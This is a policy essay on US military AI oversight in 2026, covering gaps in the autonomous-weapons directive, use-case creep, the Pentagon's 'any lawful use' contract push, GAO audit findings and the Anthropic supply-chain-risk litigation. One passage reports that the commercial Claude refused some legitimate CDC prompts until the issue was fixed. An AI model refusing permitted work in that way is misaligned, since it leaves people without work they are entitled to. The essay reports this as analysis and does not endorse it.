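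Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. With such a system, much of the difference between a semi-autonomous and an autonomous weapon is in the operating procedure, which an army can change much faster than it can change the drone.

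The same article shows how the distinction can become unclear during a single attack. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which counts as a specific target group that a human has selected. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is harder to say that a human selected those targets. The directive does not specify how tightly bounded a target group must be.

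Outsiders can see almost nothing of how officials apply the review requirements. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report stating that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Later in 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

The directive's larger limit is that it does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance or any system that is not a weapon. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the policy at the Pentagon, told DefenseScoop in 2023 that other policies already governed cyber systems.

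The last exclusion matters most for use-case creep. It leaves out the truck-finding tool, and seemingly Maven as well, as long as such software recommends targets but does not fire on them. Changing the target set of an autonomous drone may trigger two rounds of review by three senior officials, but the directive requires none for the same change to software that recommends bombing targets to a pilot, even though the pilot may drop a larger bomb than the drone carries.

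Finally, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and Congress now requires notice of such waivers. The waiver does not remove the testing requirements, so on paper the military must still test even a weapon it rushes into a war.

### The ordered rewrite

President Trump signed the White House memorandum on 5 June 2026 and gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. He also ordered an annual review of it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

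By early December, three months after the deadline, no new version had become public. The Pentagon may have issued one quietly, though the law requires it to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days. As far as is publicly known, the 2023 text still applies.

The memorandum calls for AI systems "optimized for their intended use" and for rigorous testing, and it orders standard test methods. But it also calls for agencies to share the AI they customize or develop so that it can "support multiple missions where possible". Sharing is sensible if the AI is tested for each new mission, but without those tests it invites use-case creep.

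Its definitions have a similar tension. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Robustness in that sense is useful, since conditions in war rarely match those on the test range. But testers can only sample the conditions outside the intended ones, and someone in a hurry could easily cite a good robustness score as a reason to skip the test for a new use.

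People who know the directive disagree about how much is at stake. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he feared the Pentagon would move too fast to think through the consequences. Horowitz was less worried, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. That is a reasonable expectation for failures that hurt the mission, like a missile that misses, but it is less reassuring when a system wrongly flags a civilian van as a target, because the unit that fired may never learn of the mistake.

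A Pentagon official also told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's 2023 text does not require a human operator in the loop, and it sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons.

Bringing targeting software within the directive's scope would be the most useful change for preventing creep. CSIS argues for treating the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system. Just Security's article, which favors clearer definitions over a wholesale overhaul, also calls on the Pentagon to clarify where it places AI that acts before a weapon fires. Either step could extend the retesting duties to tools like Maven. The Pentagon would then have to decide which programs count, since weather forecasts also inform strikes.

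More retesting would need more testers. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate bill would write the existing review process into law and make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

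## Who decides and checks what a system may be used for

In the United States, Congress, the armed forces and the companies that sell them AI could each try to limit a system to its defined use. The armed forces are the obvious choice because only they can see how their staff use the software every day. But in 2026, their civilian leaders were mainly trying to get AI to more users faster.

### The January 2026 memo

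On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent leaders of the Pentagon, whose newer name is the Department of War, a six-page memo setting out a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force (Department of War 2026). In its best-known sentence, Hegseth gave the acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Usage policies are the terms in which a supplier forbids certain uses of its product.

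Other parts of the memo matter at least as much for use-case creep. Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive non-statutory requirements. He also mentioned test and evaluation in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". He seems to count testing among the obstacles, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though the sentence could also mean that he wants to remove whatever is holding up the testers.

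Most American safeguards against creep are non-statutory. The 2020 ethical principles, Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's practice of legally reviewing its weapons are all department policy. Hegseth did not tell the board to waive any of these policies, but he did not exempt them from waiver either. The law of war binds American forces whatever the board decides.

He also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. A new version can make different mistakes from the old one, so testers would have to repeat their work about as often as the model changes. He wants funding decisions to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. If staff start using a tool for summarizing maintenance reports to sort intelligence as well, its usage figures rise, so use-case creep looks like success by that measure.

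Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which moving too slowly is riskier than fielding imperfect systems. He also asks for feedback from operators within days. This could expose a failing tool much sooner than an annual test would, though operators can report only the errors they notice.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in October 2026 on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for putting its ethical principles into practice. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon had counted 378 AI use cases by February 2026. GAO surveyed officials in 10 parts of the department, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI project each.

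Officials for four of the 10 Pentagon AI use cases said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Officials for three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. Six said their offices had identified operational risks. The other four offices, which had identified none, are more worrying because a careful office should look for risks.

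Ten projects are less than 3% of the 378, and GAO cautioned that its sample cannot show how common these problems are. The monitoring question was about what would happen after deployment, which officials with early-stage projects might not have known yet. Nine of the 10 components had set up oversight bodies or begun to, so the results were not all bad. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it describes oversight before Hegseth's memo told the department to speed up.

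Heavier reliance on a system is very hard to catch unless someone monitors how long analysts spend on each output and what they do next.

The central office that should help with this had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. That is one person for every 126 known use cases, although the military services do most of the oversight. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The department's working council on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in a 2022 implementation plan were still unfinished in April 2026. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem.

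The office's place in the hierarchy may be a bigger weakness than its size. It belongs to the Pentagon's chief AI office, which reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth later gave Michael the job of setting up the Barrier Removal Board. Directive 3000.09 also makes the under secretary one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. The people best placed to object to a hasty new use therefore work for an official whose job is to speed things up, though Michael may weigh speed and caution fairly.

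GAO's report also gives an outdated description of Maven, as software that detects objects in imagery, helps commands locate them and directs analysts to unusual activity. That is close to the job Robert Work gave the project in 2017 and far from the targeting role in Iran that officials and reporters described. If the Pentagon's own list of use cases describes Maven in the same way, anyone checking the system against that list would not be checking its targeting role.

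### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier knows how it trained and tested its model, and until 2026 it could write limits on its use into the contract. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what happened when one supplier insisted on such limits.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security problem at the time. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

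That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael by email that Claude was not safe for either use, given how the company had trained and tested it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department's many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a designation for companies whose products could expose the military to spying or sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The judge later held it against the government that it had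 threatened to label Claude a danger while also treating it as indispensable.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff on 6 March to remove the company's products within 180 days.

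Hegseth's memo covers every contract for AI services, so Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose models the Pentagon chose for GenAI.mil, face the same demand. His remark to Amodei implies that other suppliers had not objected, though he was negotiating when he made it. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in a personal capacity. If Palantir's technology chief is right that replacing Claude had no operational impact, one company's refusal has little effect on what the military can do as long as its competitors will sell without conditions.

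Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that the model would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work.

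Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree.

The lawsuits are about how harshly the government may treat a company that says no to it. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not give suppliers control over how the military uses their models. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it move to another.

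### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon holds that law and elected leaders should decide how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case. The institute's Joel Thayer argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president.

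Suppliers may also be bad at enforcing limits on use, for practical reasons. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. A supplier that builds limits into the model has more control, but those limits can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners helped to fix the problem.

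Critics of the clause reply that a system may perform a lawful task badly. No law prohibits an officer from asking a language model which of two villages is sheltering fighters, but that doesn't make its answer reliable. Anthropic's usage policy had a purpose similar to that of a defined use, but it listed applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready" instead of those it was meant for.

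The Pentagon could argue that the law already takes reliability into account, because commanders who relied on a tool they knew to be wildly inaccurate could be violating the rules that protect civilians. When the decision is whether to strike, this is a good argument, but only if somebody has measured the tool's accuracy in the new use. For most other tasks, such as summarizing intelligence or ranking reports, the law sets no comparable standard.

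Anthropic's two limits also raise different issues. The company set the limit on autonomous warfare mainly because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for the job, given how serious a mistake could be. Military testers could check that, and repeat the check as models improve. The limit on domestic surveillance depended partly on a political judgement that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing law. The objection to a corporate veto is stronger for surveillance, because legislators should be the ones to update the law. It is weaker for autonomous warfare unless the Pentagon does the testing itself.

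### Whether "any lawful use" leaves room for defined uses

A military can define a system's uses even under an "any lawful use" contract. The clause limits what a supplier may forbid, but a commander can still order that a model be used only to summarize maintenance reports for logistics staff. That order would bar a captain from using the model to choose which houses to search, even if the contract allowed it.

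For this to work, somebody has to write the order and enforce it. Hegseth's memo assigns neither task, but it directs the chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo's directives. If that office takes the memo's rejection of usage constraints to cover only suppliers' constraints, internal limits remain in place. If it reads the rejection more broadly, it could treat a defined use as an improper constraint on lawful applications.

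Removing suppliers' limits also removes an occasion to consider whether a new use is wise. When a contract forbids a use, an officer who wants it has to ask for a change, and someone has to explain why it is needed. Under the new clause, the military has to create that occasion itself.

The Pentagon could use a supplier's knowledge of its model without letting the supplier veto uses. A contract could require the company to disclose which uses it tested and where the model failed, then leave the decision to an officer who must record the reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, and required disclosure would help with that problem too. A supplier might play down its model's failures to win a sale, so the military would still need its own testers.

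### Congress

If the law is the only limit on what "any lawful use" contracts permit, Congress sets that limit. A statute that banned some military use of AI would narrow all of these contracts at once, without renegotiation.

So far Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorization act for 2026, the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy, requires the department to notify Congress when it waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon. Members can then ask questions, but the notice does not stop the weapon. The requirement covers only waivers under Directive 3000.09, not a Barrier Removal Board decision to drop some other test or a new use for software that only recommends targets.

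Audits cover more, but they are slow. A Senate committee report led to GAO's study of Responsible AI, which ran from September 2024 to October 2026. In that time the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to about three million people, expelled a major supplier and used AI in a war with Iran.

The Senate's proposals in 2026 would go beyond reporting. The committee bill that Liang describes would write the existing review process for autonomous weapons into law. Even a word-for-word copy of the directive would matter, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive department policy but not a statute. A statute would also protect the process from the rewrite that President Trump ordered in June, but it would be harder to correct when technology changes. If the bill keeps the directive's scope, it will still not cover decision-support systems.

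Another U.S. Senate bill, S. 4697, defines a "designated commander" as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. With a definition like this, a law could give a particular person the duty to decide whether a doubtful use is allowed. The bill also defines the term "Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence". If the term refers to the Pentagon's 2020 principles, the bill could give their rule on explicit, well-defined uses some basis in statute.

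None of this was settled in mid-October. The House had passed its version of the 2027 defence act, but the Senate had only a committee version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists the House texts but no final act. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges lawmakers to put "robust guardrails" into the final version. The Senate committee's testing and review provisions would have to survive negotiations with the House to become law.
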